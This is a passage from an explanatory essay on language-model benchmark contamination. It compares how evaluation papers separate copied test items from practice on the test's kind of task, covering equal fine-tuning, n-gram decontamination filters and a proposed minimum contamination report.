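A filter that removed only SWE-bench problems would leave those notes in the data, because they are not a copy of the benchmark item. A filter by repository would remove them only if it were applied to the pre-training data. SWE-Gym applies it only to the fine-tuning data, which would not change what the base model had already learned.

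OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, where its checks had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

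## Is practice on the test's kind of task illegitimate, and can comparisons be corrected for it?

Outsiders often can't find out which tasks a base model practised in pre-training. Anyone comparing models therefore has to decide whether practice on a benchmark's kind of task is illegitimate, and whether the comparison can correct for it. Researchers disagree, partly because they draw different conclusions from the same scores.

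### Broken rule, fair preparation or confounder?

Li and Flanigan object to task practice because it makes the terms "zero-shot" and "few-shot" untrue. In 2023, they tested 12 language models on 16 classification tasks, comparing datasets published before a model's training text was collected with datasets published afterwards. They counted how often each model beat the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common answer. Of the 192 combinations of model and dataset, 136 used a dataset old enough to be in the training text. Models beat the baseline significantly more often in those 136 than in the other 56. When earlier practice was impossible, they rarely beat it by a statistically significant margin.

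Newer datasets might be harder. To guard against this, Li and Flanigan left out tasks known to be difficult for language models and checked that models fine-tuned on each task did no worse on the recent ones. They still warn that a comparison by date produces false alarms, because much else changes over time. Such a comparison also can't separate the effect of practice on a task from the effect of copies of the test, since publishing a dataset makes both available.

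Li and Flanigan also read the fine-tuning data of two models built on Meta's LLaMA. Vicuna's data contained 33 examples of an inference test called RTE, and Vicuna beat LLaMA on that test by 10.6 points. But Alpaca, the other model, beat LLaMA by 24.2 points on a test they found no examples of, so fine-tuning evidently raised scores for other reasons too. The objection to the label still holds, though all these models are long out of date.

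Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt introduced the term "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), and regard the practice as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Pre-training teaches a model to continue text, while users want it to answer questions, so developers look for data that narrow the gap. Some put question-and-answer data into pre-training. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mixtures of pre-training data partly by checking which ones raised benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method, in which a classifier scores web documents by how closely they resemble benchmark examples and developers keep the top-scoring 10% of the text.

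A ban on practising the test's kind of task would be hard to enforce, because outsiders can't reliably detect what a model has trained on. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare such practice to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't forbid altitude training, and other athletes took it up. For language models, the equivalent is to give every model the same preparation just before the test.

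Spiesberger and colleagues also consider practice on the test's kind of task a confounder, but they state the objection that making models familiar with common tasks may be a proper aim of development, not a defect. This objection is much stronger for MBPP's everyday programming problems than for ZebraLogic's puzzles, which have little use outside a test.

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt asks whether one would prefer a weaker student who prepared well for an exam or a better student who prepared less. An employer who needs the work done tomorrow might sensibly choose the first. An employer who will train the new recruit anyway should choose the second, and so needs exam results that are adjusted for preparation.

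### Fifty-six models and one equation

To find out how much preparation matters, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. Most developers don't publish their training data, so the researchers divided the models by date instead. They chose November 2023 as the cutoff because around then developers' reports began to mention practices such as adding instruction data to pre-training.

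Newer models may also score higher because their developers spent more computing power on them. The researchers estimated this as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For Llama 2 7B, which trained on 2 trillion tokens, that comes to 6 × (7 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>12</sup>), or about 8.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> arithmetic operations. They then fitted this equation to the scores on each benchmark:

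$$A = \alpha \max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon$$

- $A$ is the model's accuracy and $C$ is its pre-training compute.
- $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 0.25 on MMLU because each question has four options.
- $c_e$ is the value of $\log C$ at which models start to do better than guessing. Below it, the first term is zero.
- $\alpha$ is the accuracy gained for each further unit of $\log C$.
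- $N$ is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one.
- $\theta$ is therefore the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute.
- $\epsilon$ is whatever the other terms fail to explain.

Suppose, with logarithms to base 10, that $c_e$ is 22, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $\theta$ is 0.07. An older model with 10<sup>23</sup> operations should score 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45 on MMLU, and a newer one with the same compute should score 0.52. The older model would need more than twice the compute to reach 0.52.

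The actual lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data for three passes. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 maths problems. Many older models improved greatly, including some that had been at the level of guessing, while newer ones gained little. The lead on MMLU fell from 7.3 points to −0.5, and the difference was no longer significant on either benchmark.

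The average model also moved 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and the largest move was 21 places. Progress since November 2023, measured by the best accuracy for a given amount of compute, shrank to about a sixth of its apparent size.

Some abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly also emerged more gradually. Before fine-tuning, the older models began to score above chance on MMLU at about 10<sup>22</sup> operations. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice examples, they did so at about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup>. Part of what had looked like an ability unique to large models was the ability to handle the test's format.

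The researchers checked that their remedy can cancel a known amount of practice. They fine-tuned copies of the older models on the task data, which gave the copies about the same lead over the originals as the newer models had. When they fine-tuned both the copies and the originals, the lead disappeared. They also divided the 56 models by language instead of date. Models trained on both English and Chinese led the mainly English ones by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, and equal fine-tuning removed that lead too. However, the two ways of dividing the models overlap considerably.

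### Memorised questions or a familiar format?

The newer models might have led because they had seen MMLU's questions. To test this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used two other benchmarks with four answer choices per question, ARC-Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense).

Researchers usually score both by the "cloze" method, in which the model is not shown the options. For a question such as "Which gas do plants absorb?", the program calculates the probability the model assigns to each possible answer, such as "carbon dioxide" or "oxygen", as a continuation of the question. It counts the most probable one as the model's answer. MMLU questions instead list the options as A, B, C and D, and the model has to give a letter.

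With cloze scoring, newer models had no significant lead on ARC-Challenge or HellaSwag. When the researchers rewrote the same questions with lettered options, the newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. Fine-tuning all the models on multiple-choice questions removed this lead. The newer models' lead on MMLU also disappeared under cloze scoring.

Memorised answers should have helped in both versions, because a model that has memorised "carbon dioxide" will also assign those words a higher probability. A model that had memorised lettered copies of the questions might gain only from the lettered version, but this would have to be true of three separate benchmarks. Practice in choosing letters is the simpler explanation. If it is correct, the newer models did not necessarily have more knowledge than the older ones.

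A shared answer format seems to account for a 7-point lead here, though few researchers would call it contamination. Filtering by dataset or subject identity would leave practice with this format in the training data, because nearly any set of questions with lettered answers provides it.

Fine-tuning also removed the newer models' lead on GPQA and on MuSR's murder mysteries. Hugging Face had chosen these two for its public leaderboard partly because models were unlikely to have seen them. On two harder benchmarks, the lead shrank by only 19% (MMLU Pro) and 33% (MATH Level 5), and remained significant on both.

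Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that their practice data did not match these tests well enough. For example, MMLU Pro has ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four. When they deleted six wrong options from every MMLU Pro question, the lead that remained after fine-tuning fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. These results do not rule out the possibility that newer models are somewhat better at hard questions.

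### What a causal reading assumes

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues set out what is required to conclude that newer models led only because of practice. In their causal model, a model's date affects both its compute and its amount of task practice, and all three affect accuracy. Nobody can observe the practice directly, so they treat fine-tuning as a way of setting it to the same level for every model.

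Giving every model the same additional practice corrects the comparison only if practice stops helping beyond some point. Otherwise, a model that started with more practice would still be ahead. Fine-tuning a finished base model must also have much the same effect as mixing task data into pre-training.

The second assumption has some support. A classifier given only a model's compute and score could tell older models from newer ones 64.6% of the time on MMLU and 73.9% on GSM8K. After the researchers fine-tuned the older models on 64,000 examples, its accuracy fell to about 52% on both, close to guessing. This shows that the scores became similar, but the models may still have learned different things.

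Under these assumptions, practice accounts for 7.1 points of the newer models' lead on MMLU and 16.8 on GSM8K. The estimate for everything else is −0.4 points on MMLU and 0.0 on GSM8K, with standard errors of 0.9 and 3.2. The 95% interval for GSM8K is therefore

$$0.0 \pm 1.96 \times 3.2 \approx \pm 6.3 \text{ points},$$

so newer models could still be several points better at school maths for reasons unconnected with practice.

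A harder problem is that fine-tuning can teach ability as well as familiarity. The multiple-choice data probably taught the models little of the knowledge that MMLU tests. But the maths data contained about 200 million tokens of problems like GSM8K's, and an older model might well learn multi-step reasoning from them. If newer models had already learned that skill in pre-training, giving every model the same fine-tuning would erase a real advantage. We would therefore expect equal scores afterwards whether the newer models had only practised the task or had learned some mathematics earlier than the others.

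### Larger tests of the remedy

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the remedy much more widely. They fine-tuned 61 models, none larger than 14 billion parameters, separately for each of 24 benchmarks, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. They then measured how far the benchmarks agreed about which models were better, using Kendall's τ:

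$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs of models ranked the same way} - \text{pairs ranked in opposite ways}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The average was 0.52 for the models as released and 0.76 after fine-tuning. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed about which of two models was better 76% of the time before fine-tuning and 88% afterwards. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

Greater agreement between benchmarks does not prove that the new ranking is right. After fine-tuning, a single statistical factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and that factor rose with pre-training compute. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the other factors reflected uneven practice. But if some models were really better at maths and others at reading, fine-tuning that removed those differences would also make the benchmarks agree more.

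Their best evidence against this comes from a measurement that needs no fine-tuning. They tested how well each base model predicted ordinary text from 2025, which none of the models could have seen. The resulting ranking agreed well with the benchmark ranking after fine-tuning (average τ of 0.78), so the ranking after fine-tuning seems to reflect something the base models already had. For instruction-tuned models, the average τ was only 0.51.

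The choice of benchmarks may make the method look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues excluded six benchmarks for anomalies during fine-tuning, such as a failure to improve more than a fifth of the models. They also needed benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples, which many newer ones lack. To apply the method to ZebraLogic, someone would have to generate practice puzzles, and puzzles worded more like the benchmark's would prepare the models better.

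The computing required is another obstacle. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 10,000 hours on H100 chips to fine-tune their models, compared with about 400 to evaluate them. The method also requires permission to fine-tune the models, which some companies don't readily give outsiders. Zhang and colleagues reply that fewer benchmarks are needed when rankings carry over from one to another. They recommend the adjusted test for choosing a model to adapt, and the ordinary test for judging a model that is ready to use.

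### Does it suit models trained to reason?

In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) independently tried the remedy on models trained to reason step by step. They first showed that ordinary fine-tuning is unreliable for this purpose. They trained one small Qwen maths model on 1,000 examples from each of four public reasoning datasets in turn, and its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. An evaluator's choice of practice data could therefore decide the result.

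Their alternative uses reinforcement learning and needs only one question with a known answer:

1. The model practises on that one question until it has learned the form of the task.
2. It then practises on the benchmark's own questions, without the answers. It writes 32 responses to each and receives a reward for those that match the most common answer.

The second step can fail badly without the first. On a test of medical diagnosis, a small Qwen model that skipped the first step learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time. In a trial on GSM8K, the method with both steps took 6.6 times as long as an ordinary evaluation, while conventional fine-tuning took 32 times as long.

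In published results, reasoning versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored an average of 27 points more than the base model. After Wang and Heckel had applied their method to all the models, most of the gap was gone. They found the same pattern with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters and a version of it called Oat-Zero, which had been through reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

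| | MATH-500, published | MATH-500, after equal practice | OlympiadBench, published | OlympiadBench, after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.6 | 40.5 | 0.1 | 9.6 |
| Oat-Zero | 50.0 | 46.3 | 14.7 | 12.5 |
| Lead of Oat-Zero | 49.4 | 5.8 | 14.6 | 2.9 |

A base model that goes from 0.6% to 40.5% with one known answer can't have been that bad at mathematics, so its published score must mostly reflect trouble with the form of the task. Oat-Zero's score fell a little, perhaps because the published figures come from a different setup.

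Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are artefacts of familiarity with the kind of task. However, their method is itself reinforcement learning on maths questions, so they gave the base model a small amount of the same training whose effect they wanted to measure. Their results show that a base model can reproduce most of the gain with little training, but the original training may still have taught the model something.

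The Qwen results may also reflect memorisation. Mingqi Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete more than half of the MATH-500 questions word for word, so the extra practice may have helped it recall answers. Wang and Heckel had Qwen practise on one half of MATH-500 and tested it on the other, and scores on the two halves were nearly the same. This does not rule out recall, because Qwen had probably seen both halves in pre-training. The Llama results are less open to this objection.

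DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning, kept its lead over the base model even after equal practice. The method therefore doesn't erase every difference between models. Wang and Heckel take the remaining lead as a sign that imitating a strong teacher can improve reasoning itself.

These comparisons don't show whether equal practice would work for the leading models, which go through much longer reinforcement learning. The reasoning models tested have at most 7 billion parameters. Wang and Heckel also limited answers to 3,072 tokens, which may cut off a model that has learned to reason at greater length. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues limited their practice examples to 600 tokens, and examples that short might teach a reasoning model to stop too early.

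The saturation assumption is also less plausible for such models. If a developer has trained a model on millions of problems and its scores are still rising, a few hundred steps of practice won't raise a rival model's scores to the same level. Rewarding the most common answer also doesn't suit programming, where agreement between a model's attempts is a poor guide to whether the code is correct.

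### Which overlap undermines which claim?

Much of the dispute over legitimacy disappears once the claim is specific:

| Claim based on the score | Overlap that would undermine it | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| The model can solve new problems of this kind | Exact or semantic duplicates of test items | New items from the same source |
| It can do so without having practised the task | Any training examples of the task | A search of the training data for the task |
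| It reasons well in general | Category overlap or a familiar format | Held-out categories and control benchmarks |
| Model A does this task better than model B as released | Duplicates in either model's training data | New items for both models |
| Model A is a better model to adapt than model B | Unequal practice on the task or its format | Equal fine-tuning |

A hospital choosing a diagnostic model to use without further training needs the fourth claim, and for that hospital a model's practice on similar cases is an advantage. A hospital that plans to fine-tune a model on its own records needs the fifth. In Wang and Heckel's diagnosis test, practice raised the small model Gemma-3-1B's score from 21.9% to 42.3%, so the second hospital would badly underestimate the model if it relied on the score as released.

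Hardt argues in his essay that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks, because the order of models has often carried over from one dataset to another when the scores have not. Hardt (2025) has since published a book with the same title. In October 2026, Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) summarised his view of benchmarks as fundamentally broken but not beyond repair.

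Equal fine-tuning repairs only the comparison, and the extra practice makes each model's own score weaker evidence of general reasoning.

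## What do reasoning-model papers report about contamination?

Equal fine-tuning requires access to the models. Most readers have only the paper that announces a model, so they must infer from its account of contamination which kinds of overlap the developers looked for. The papers compared here are an illustrative sample. They describe their checks in enough detail to compare, so their developers were probably more careful than average, and the sample does not show how common each practice is.

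### Four checks from 2026

In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on prompts for writing, following instructions and making decisions. They compared 12,999 candidate prompts with those in five benchmarks. They removed a prompt if it matched a benchmark prompt exactly, apart from formatting, or if the two shared both a run of words and a specific "anchor", such as a quoted title, a name or a long reference document. The filter removed 27 prompts (0.2%), of which 12 matched WritingBench and 15 matched Creative Writing v3.

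Weng and colleagues deliberately kept training prompts that had only "generic task-type or template-level similarities" to the tests. Under the anchor rule, a training prompt stays if it has no title, name or source in common with a test prompt, even if, for example, both ask for a 500-word story told by a lighthouse keeper and share a long run of words.

This choice matters most for IFEval and IFBench, which test whether a model follows explicit instructions. About 5,000 of the training prompts came from VerInstruct, a collection of prompts that also contain explicit instructions. Weng and colleagues extracted 8,887 checkable constraints from these prompts, such as required words and paragraph counts, and used programs to reward models for meeting them. Four models' scores then rose by 2.1 to 12.1 points on IFEval and by 3.4 to 7.9 points on IFBench, although the filter had detected no overlap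 with either benchmark.

These gains could come from practice on the task category, a better general ability to follow instructions, or both. The researchers had already sorted the training constraints into 11 types, so they could have scored test items with familiar constraint types separately from the rest to help distinguish the two explanations.

In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) built 1,535 training tasks for AI agents that work through a computer's command line. They compared the instructions for these tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, about 5 million pairs in all, and found no pair that shared a run of 13 tokens. To look for paraphrases, they ranked the pairs by three measures of similar wording and gave the top 190 to a language model judge, which classified none as contaminated or uncertain.

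One of the three measures is the Jaccard similarity of two texts' five-word runs:

$$J_5 = \frac{\text{runs found in both texts}}{\text{runs found in either text}}$$

The highest value Zou and colleagues found was 0.006. The measure penalises differences in length, so copied text can also score low. If someone copied a 60-word question into a 1,000-word instruction, the texts would share 56 of 996 runs and score only 0.056, which is still about nine times 0.006.

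The judge was given a narrow definition of contamination. A training task counted only if it copied or lightly paraphrased a test item, or if it changed the names but kept the item's distinctive structure and solution. Shared tools, subject knowledge and ways of working did not count. The benchmarks included 250 cipher problems from KOR-Bench, and the judge found no contamination in the 20 pairs it read that involved them. But a training task about decoding a message with a different cipher would not have counted, so this result doesn't show whether the model had practised ciphers.

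Zou and colleagues compared only the task instructions. In *WorkBorne*, a similar project with 7,882 tasks, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) also searched 15,485 trajectories, which are complete records of a stronger model working through the tasks. Even when an instruction doesn't overlap with a benchmark, the agent may open a file that contains a benchmark solution, which then enters the training data through the trajectory.

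Zhou and colleagues found no overlap with benchmarks in three checks. They searched the trajectories, including the model's reasoning and tool outputs, for 13-grams from 350 benchmark instructions. They also inspected the 33 pairs of training and test instructions with the most similar wording, and searched each task's construction records for benchmark names and other signs of where the task came from.

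After fine-tuning on these trajectories, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 43.1% to 61.8%. The check supports the claim that the model had not trained on those 89 tasks, but it doesn't show how much of the 18.7-point gain depends on practice at command-line work, which the training data was meant to provide. The model's average score on ClawEval, a broader test of agents, rose from 75.0 to 80.2. The model gained about a third of the points it had been missing on Terminal-Bench and a fifth of those it had been missing on ClawEval. Some of the improvement extended beyond one benchmark, but ClawEval also consists of agent tasks, so it doesn't show whether the model improved at very different kinds of work.

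*From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (Chanda, Sureka and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the four checks. The paper introduces TaskMixPGM, a method for choosing how much of each task to include in fine-tuning. The researchers distinguish relatedness between tasks from leakage of test items. For example, their data include AQuA and StrategyQA, two question sets that require multi-step reasoning, as the benchmark BBH does. They regard this relatedness as normal in general-purpose training and audit only for leaked items.

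They compared 6,072,160 examples from 309 tasks with six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Test items | Exact copies | Items sharing a 13-gram | Share of items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 5,761 | 0 | 30 | 0.52 |
| GPQA | 1,192 | 0 | 1 | 0.08 |
| IFEval | 541 | 0 | 5 | 0.92 |
| MATH-hard | 1,324 | 0 | 275 | 20.77 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 0 | 112 | 0.93 |
| MuSR | 756 | 0 | 1 | 0.13 |

Chanda and colleagues treat the 275 MATH-hard items as candidates that someone still has to review, because many math problems share standard phrases and expressions. They also describe a search for paraphrases, but the published counts cover only exact copies and 13-gram matches.

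The audit covered the whole pool of examples, while each fine-tuning run used only 25,000 or 50,000 of them. Even 50,000 is less than 1% of the pool, so most of the matching examples may not have been used in any run. But a few leaked questions could change which method scores higher in the closest comparisons. With 25,000 examples, TaskMixPGM's score for Qwen2-7B on MATH-hard was 20.96%, against 20.85% for giving every task equal weight, a lead of about one and a half correct answers on 1,324 questions. For Qwen3.5-9B with 50,000 examples, the lead over the next-best method was 2.98 points, or about 39 answers, which is much harder to attribute to a few leaked questions.

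Chanda and colleagues also argue that the older training collections, such as T0 and GLUE, can't contain the test items in GPQA, IFEval and MuSR, because the collections appeared before those items were written. The argument is strong for the fine-tuning data, but it doesn't extend to every base model. Qwen3.5 came out in 2026, after all six benchmarks, so its pre-training data could include any of them.

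### Checks that reach pre-training

All four groups started from base models that other organisations had trained, so they could check only the data they added. So did Guha and colleagues when they filtered the OpenThoughts data. Developers who do all the training themselves can also check data from earlier stages. The Olmo 3 team, for example, searched the data used late in pre-training.

Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes three filters. Anthropic removed documents that contained at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark. For longer test items, it removed documents in which more than 40% of 20-token runs overlapped with a benchmark. It also removed documents with canary strings, unique codes that benchmark authors insert so that developers can find copies.

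These filters target benchmark material and leave other problems of the same kind in the training data. They also probably missed some benchmark material. On AIME problems, the model sometimes made mistakes in its intermediate steps but still gave the right answer, and Anthropic concluded that some questions and answers had probably stayed in the training data in a form the filters could not detect. The AIME score may therefore be inflated, by an unknown amount.

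### "Shared tasks, no identical samples"

Developers who train models on generated puzzles often acknowledge that their task categories overlap with benchmarks, but rule out copied puzzles. SynLogic (Liu et al.) states that "several tasks overlap between our selected tasks and current benchmarks", and names KOR-Bench and BBEH. Liu and colleagues add that their programs can generate so many puzzles that an identical one is very unlikely, and that they checked and found "no identical samples".

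The two parts of this statement use different identity keys. Let $g_{\text{item}}$ label each puzzle by its exact text and $g_{\text{cat}}$ by its task category. For training data $D$ and test data $T$, Liu and colleagues report that

$$g_{\text{item}}(D) \cap g_{\text{item}}(T) = \varnothing \quad \text{but} \quad g_{\text{cat}}(D) \cap g_{\text{cat}}(T) \neq \varnothing.$$

The search therefore rules out shared puzzles at the level of exact text, but not practice on the category.

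The argument that the large number of possible puzzles makes copies unlikely applies to only 33 of SynLogic's 35 tasks. Liu and colleagues took the data for the other two, zebra puzzles and ARC-AGI, from existing public collections instead of generating it randomly. For those two tasks, the only evidence against copies is the search for identical samples.

*SLR* (2025) describes a system that generates logic problems. For each problem, a model proposes a general rule, and a program runs the rule to check whether it gives the right results. The paper makes the broader claim that overlap with existing data is "statistically negligible" because every problem is synthetic. This is reasonable if "existing data" means the text used to train a base model before the problems were generated. But developers can also use SLR for training, with the same program checking the answers. A model trained this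 way has been trained on the same kind of problem and with the same scoring program as the test, even if its training data included no test problems.

The phrase "out-of-distribution" can also be misleading. *SAT-RL* applies it to a test on Enigmata puzzles after training on 1,260 synthetic logic problems and a separate collection called SAT-Bench. Here the phrase means that the test comes from a different dataset. Readers who want to know which Enigmata puzzles belong to held-out categories would have to compare the lists of puzzle types and decide whether to count close relatives as the same type.

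*MindLoom* (2026) describes an identity filter more exactly. It generates new reasoning problems from existing ones and records which dataset each new problem came from. Before training, it removes everything derived from three sources that match its tests: AIME 2025, SciBench (university science problems) and HLE (a broad test of expert knowledge). The source label stays with a problem when a model rewrites it, so this method can catch the kind of error that put GPQA questions into Soofi S.

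*MindLoom* removed the 500 questions in MATH-500 and anything derived from the three excluded sources, but kept problems from the training part of the MATH dataset. The model therefore still trained on many competition problems written for the same dataset as MATH-500. A high MATH-500 score would show that the model can solve new problems of that kind, but it would be weak evidence of transfer to an unfamiliar kind of mathematics.

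The table below compares these disclosures. "Not addressed by the rule" means that a new problem of the same kind would normally pass the filter.

| Source | What the developers compared | What counted as a match | Result | Category overlap | Did the check cover pre-training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guha and colleagues | Fine-tuning examples and test questions | One shared 13-gram, or 75% Indel similarity | In trials, missed 12 of 3,092 contaminated examples | Not addressed by the rule | No |
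| Ettinger and colleagues | Training documents and all parts of each benchmark | Weighted n-gram overlap above a threshold | Over 60,000 examples removed for DROP | Partly removed, and discussed | Late stages |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | Training documents and benchmarks | Five exact question-and-answer pairs, 40% overlap in 20-token runs, or a canary string | Some AIME material probably remained | Not addressed by the rule | Yes |
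| Liu and colleagues | Puzzles and benchmark items | Identical sample | None found | Acknowledged | No |
| *MindLoom* | Source labels of generated problems and benchmarks | Same source | Three sources excluded, plus the MATH-500 questions | MATH training problems kept | No |
| Weng and colleagues | 12,999 prompts and five benchmarks | Exact match, or shared words plus an anchor | 27 prompts removed | Kept deliberately | No |
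| Zou and colleagues | 1,535 task instructions and 3,251 test items | Shared 13-gram, or a copy or close paraphrase according to a judge | None found, 190 pairs reviewed | Excluded from the definition | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | Instructions, metadata and 15,485 trajectories, and 350 test instructions | Shared 13-gram, or the same task on inspection | None found, 33 pairs inspected | Not addressed by the rule | No |
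| Chanda and colleagues | 6,072,160 examples and six benchmarks | Exact match or shared 13-gram | No exact copies, 424 test items to review | Treated as normal | No |

The numbers in the "Result" column are not comparable because Weng and colleagues count training prompts, Zou and colleagues count pairs, and Chanda and colleagues count test items. If one test question matched 50 training examples, the three counts would be 50, 50 and 1.

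### Why "no overlap found" depends on the unit

*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* describes models trained and tested on a corrected version of Enigmata in which every puzzle has its own identifier, so a search for shared identifiers finds nothing. For the original crosswords, the researchers compared individual clues and found that 84.8% of the clue-and-answer pairs in the evaluation puzzles also appeared word for word in the training puzzles. A program had assembled the crosswords from a common pool of clues, so a model could have filled in a new grid from memory. The researchers removed the whole crossword family, partly for this reason.

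They used a different unit for the sliding-tile fifteen puzzle. No test board was identical to a training board or one move away from it. This is a sensible definition of a near copy, because anyone who knows the solution to a board can solve its neighbour with at most one extra move.

But that comparison can't detect a habit that carries over to new boards. Two errors in the original generator made 3,070 of its 6,024 boards unsolvable, so a model that always answered "no solution" would have scored about 50%. A model could learn this from the training boards and score higher on new test boards. Only a filter that matched on the generator or the kind of puzzle would have removed those training boards. The researchers instead fixed the generator, which is the better remedy because it also makes the test valid.

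The researchers split the paper's other benchmarks by different units, so "disjoint" means something different for each benchmark. They divided NVIDIA's collection of mathematics, science and programming problems so that no prompt appeared in more than one set. They divided Gaia2, a test of personal-assistant agents, by "universe", a simulated collection of one user's emails, contacts and files. An agent tested on a new universe can't rely on remembered contacts, but it has already encountered the applications, which are the same in every universe.

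The size of a category also affects how much overlap a search will find. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested models on addition and then searched the public post-training data for the same equations:

| Length of the numbers | Different test equations | Found in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Two digits | 98 | 76 |
| Four digits | 98 | 1 |
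| Six digits | 98 | 0 |

There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers but 81 million of four-digit numbers, so a random four-digit equation is much less likely to recur. The task category is addition in every row. A search for only six-digit equations would find no overlap, even though the model had been trained on addition. The researchers also compared each equation with others that had the same answer and the same pattern of carrying, to see whether the models were recalling particular equations.

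For any unit and measure of similarity $s$, the share of test items that a search flags can be written as

$$F(\tau) = \frac{1}{|T|}\,\Big|\Big\{\,t \in T : \max_{x \in D} s(x, t) \ge \tau \Big\}\Big|,$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold. Raising $\tau$ can only lower $F$ or leave it unchanged. A report that $F$ is zero therefore applies to one unit, one measure and one threshold. The threshold on the computer-task scale in *Gym-Anything*, where Aggarwal and colleagues treat shared steps as acceptable, is a choice of this kind. The result also depends on which pairs a judge reads. Zou and colleagues' judge read 190 of about 5 million, or 0.004%, chosen for similar wording, so two tasks with the same solution and different wording may never have reached it.

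The 13-gram results for MATH-hard show the opposite problem. Chanda and colleagues would have flagged a fifth of the benchmark as contaminated if they had counted every match, and none of it if they had searched only for exact copies. Neither figure is a good estimate of contamination until someone reads the matches.

*A Model Can Help Itself* (2025), a paper on training a model with its own answers, pools the matches from five tests: identical text, identical text after ignoring digits, a shared run of 32 words, a shared run of 13 tokens, and 75% Indel similarity. Ignoring digits catches problems that use the same template with new numbers. The paper then reviews the matches and rejects those that consist only of standard instructions, common definitions, runs of numbers or similar material.

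The SePT paper also reports results separately for flagged and unflagged test items. SePT led a comparison method by 19.6 points on flagged items and 25.1 on unflagged ones. If copies had produced the lead, it should have been larger on the flagged items. The two uncertainty ranges overlap (13.1 to 26.1 points and 22.1 to 28.2), so the difference between the leads may be chance. The lead on unflagged items is still large, and it doesn't depend on the overlaps the search found. A paper could report results for trained and held-out categories separately in the same way.

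### A minimum report

A developer who wants readers to be able to interpret a score needs to publish at least five things. The entries in the right-hand column are invented:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| The identity key, and how the developers assigned it | Task category. Two people mapped generator names to 30 categories and counted "Einstein riddles" as zebra puzzles. |
| Counts before and after filtering | 50,000 training puzzles before, 49,960 after removing copies. Of these, 15,000 share a category with the benchmark. |
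| Results by category | A gain of 30 points on the six benchmark categories used in training and 6 points on the four held-out categories. |
| A control benchmark | A gain of 3 points on a separate reasoning test in prose. |
| Known exposure of the base model | Its training text is unpublished. It completes 5% of shortened test questions word for word. |

The key should come with examples of borderline decisions, because readers can't otherwise tell whether two versions of Skyscraper count as one category. The counts should cover both the examples used and the pool they came from. In this example, the item filter removed only 40 puzzles, and readers need the third figure to learn that 30% of the remaining data gives practice on the benchmark's categories.

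Splitting the results usually takes little work, since the developers already have a score for every item and need only label each item with its category. But if every benchmark category occurs in the training data, they must train another model with some categories left out, which takes much more compute. In that case they could at least publish the number of training examples in each category next to its score. Readers could then see whether the model scores best on the categories with the most training examples, though categories also differ in difficulty.

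The last row is limited to known exposure because a complete account is often impossible. Developers who fine-tune someone else's model can still test whether it completes shortened questions, as Haoze Wu and colleagues did, and report the result as a test for memorised text only. Those with access to the training data can also report whether an overlap exists and at which stage it entered. The addition study, for example, assigned each equation to the first post-training stage in which it appeared.

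These requirements complement the recommendations in *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), which reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Its recommendations, mainly for people who build benchmarks, are to define the ability precisely, test for contamination, keep some items private and investigate whether common training data include the benchmark's sources. It also recommends comparing models statistically, analyzing errors and arguing explicitly that the test measures the intended ability.

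The two sets of requirements differ most over private items. Keeping a set of zebra puzzles private protects against copying, but a developer can still train on a million other zebra puzzles. The benchmark's makers can't see that training, so the developer has to report it. A developer could also complete all five rows for a poorly designed logic test without showing that the test measures logic. The benchmark's makers have to make that argument, and Bean and colleagues directly ask them to.
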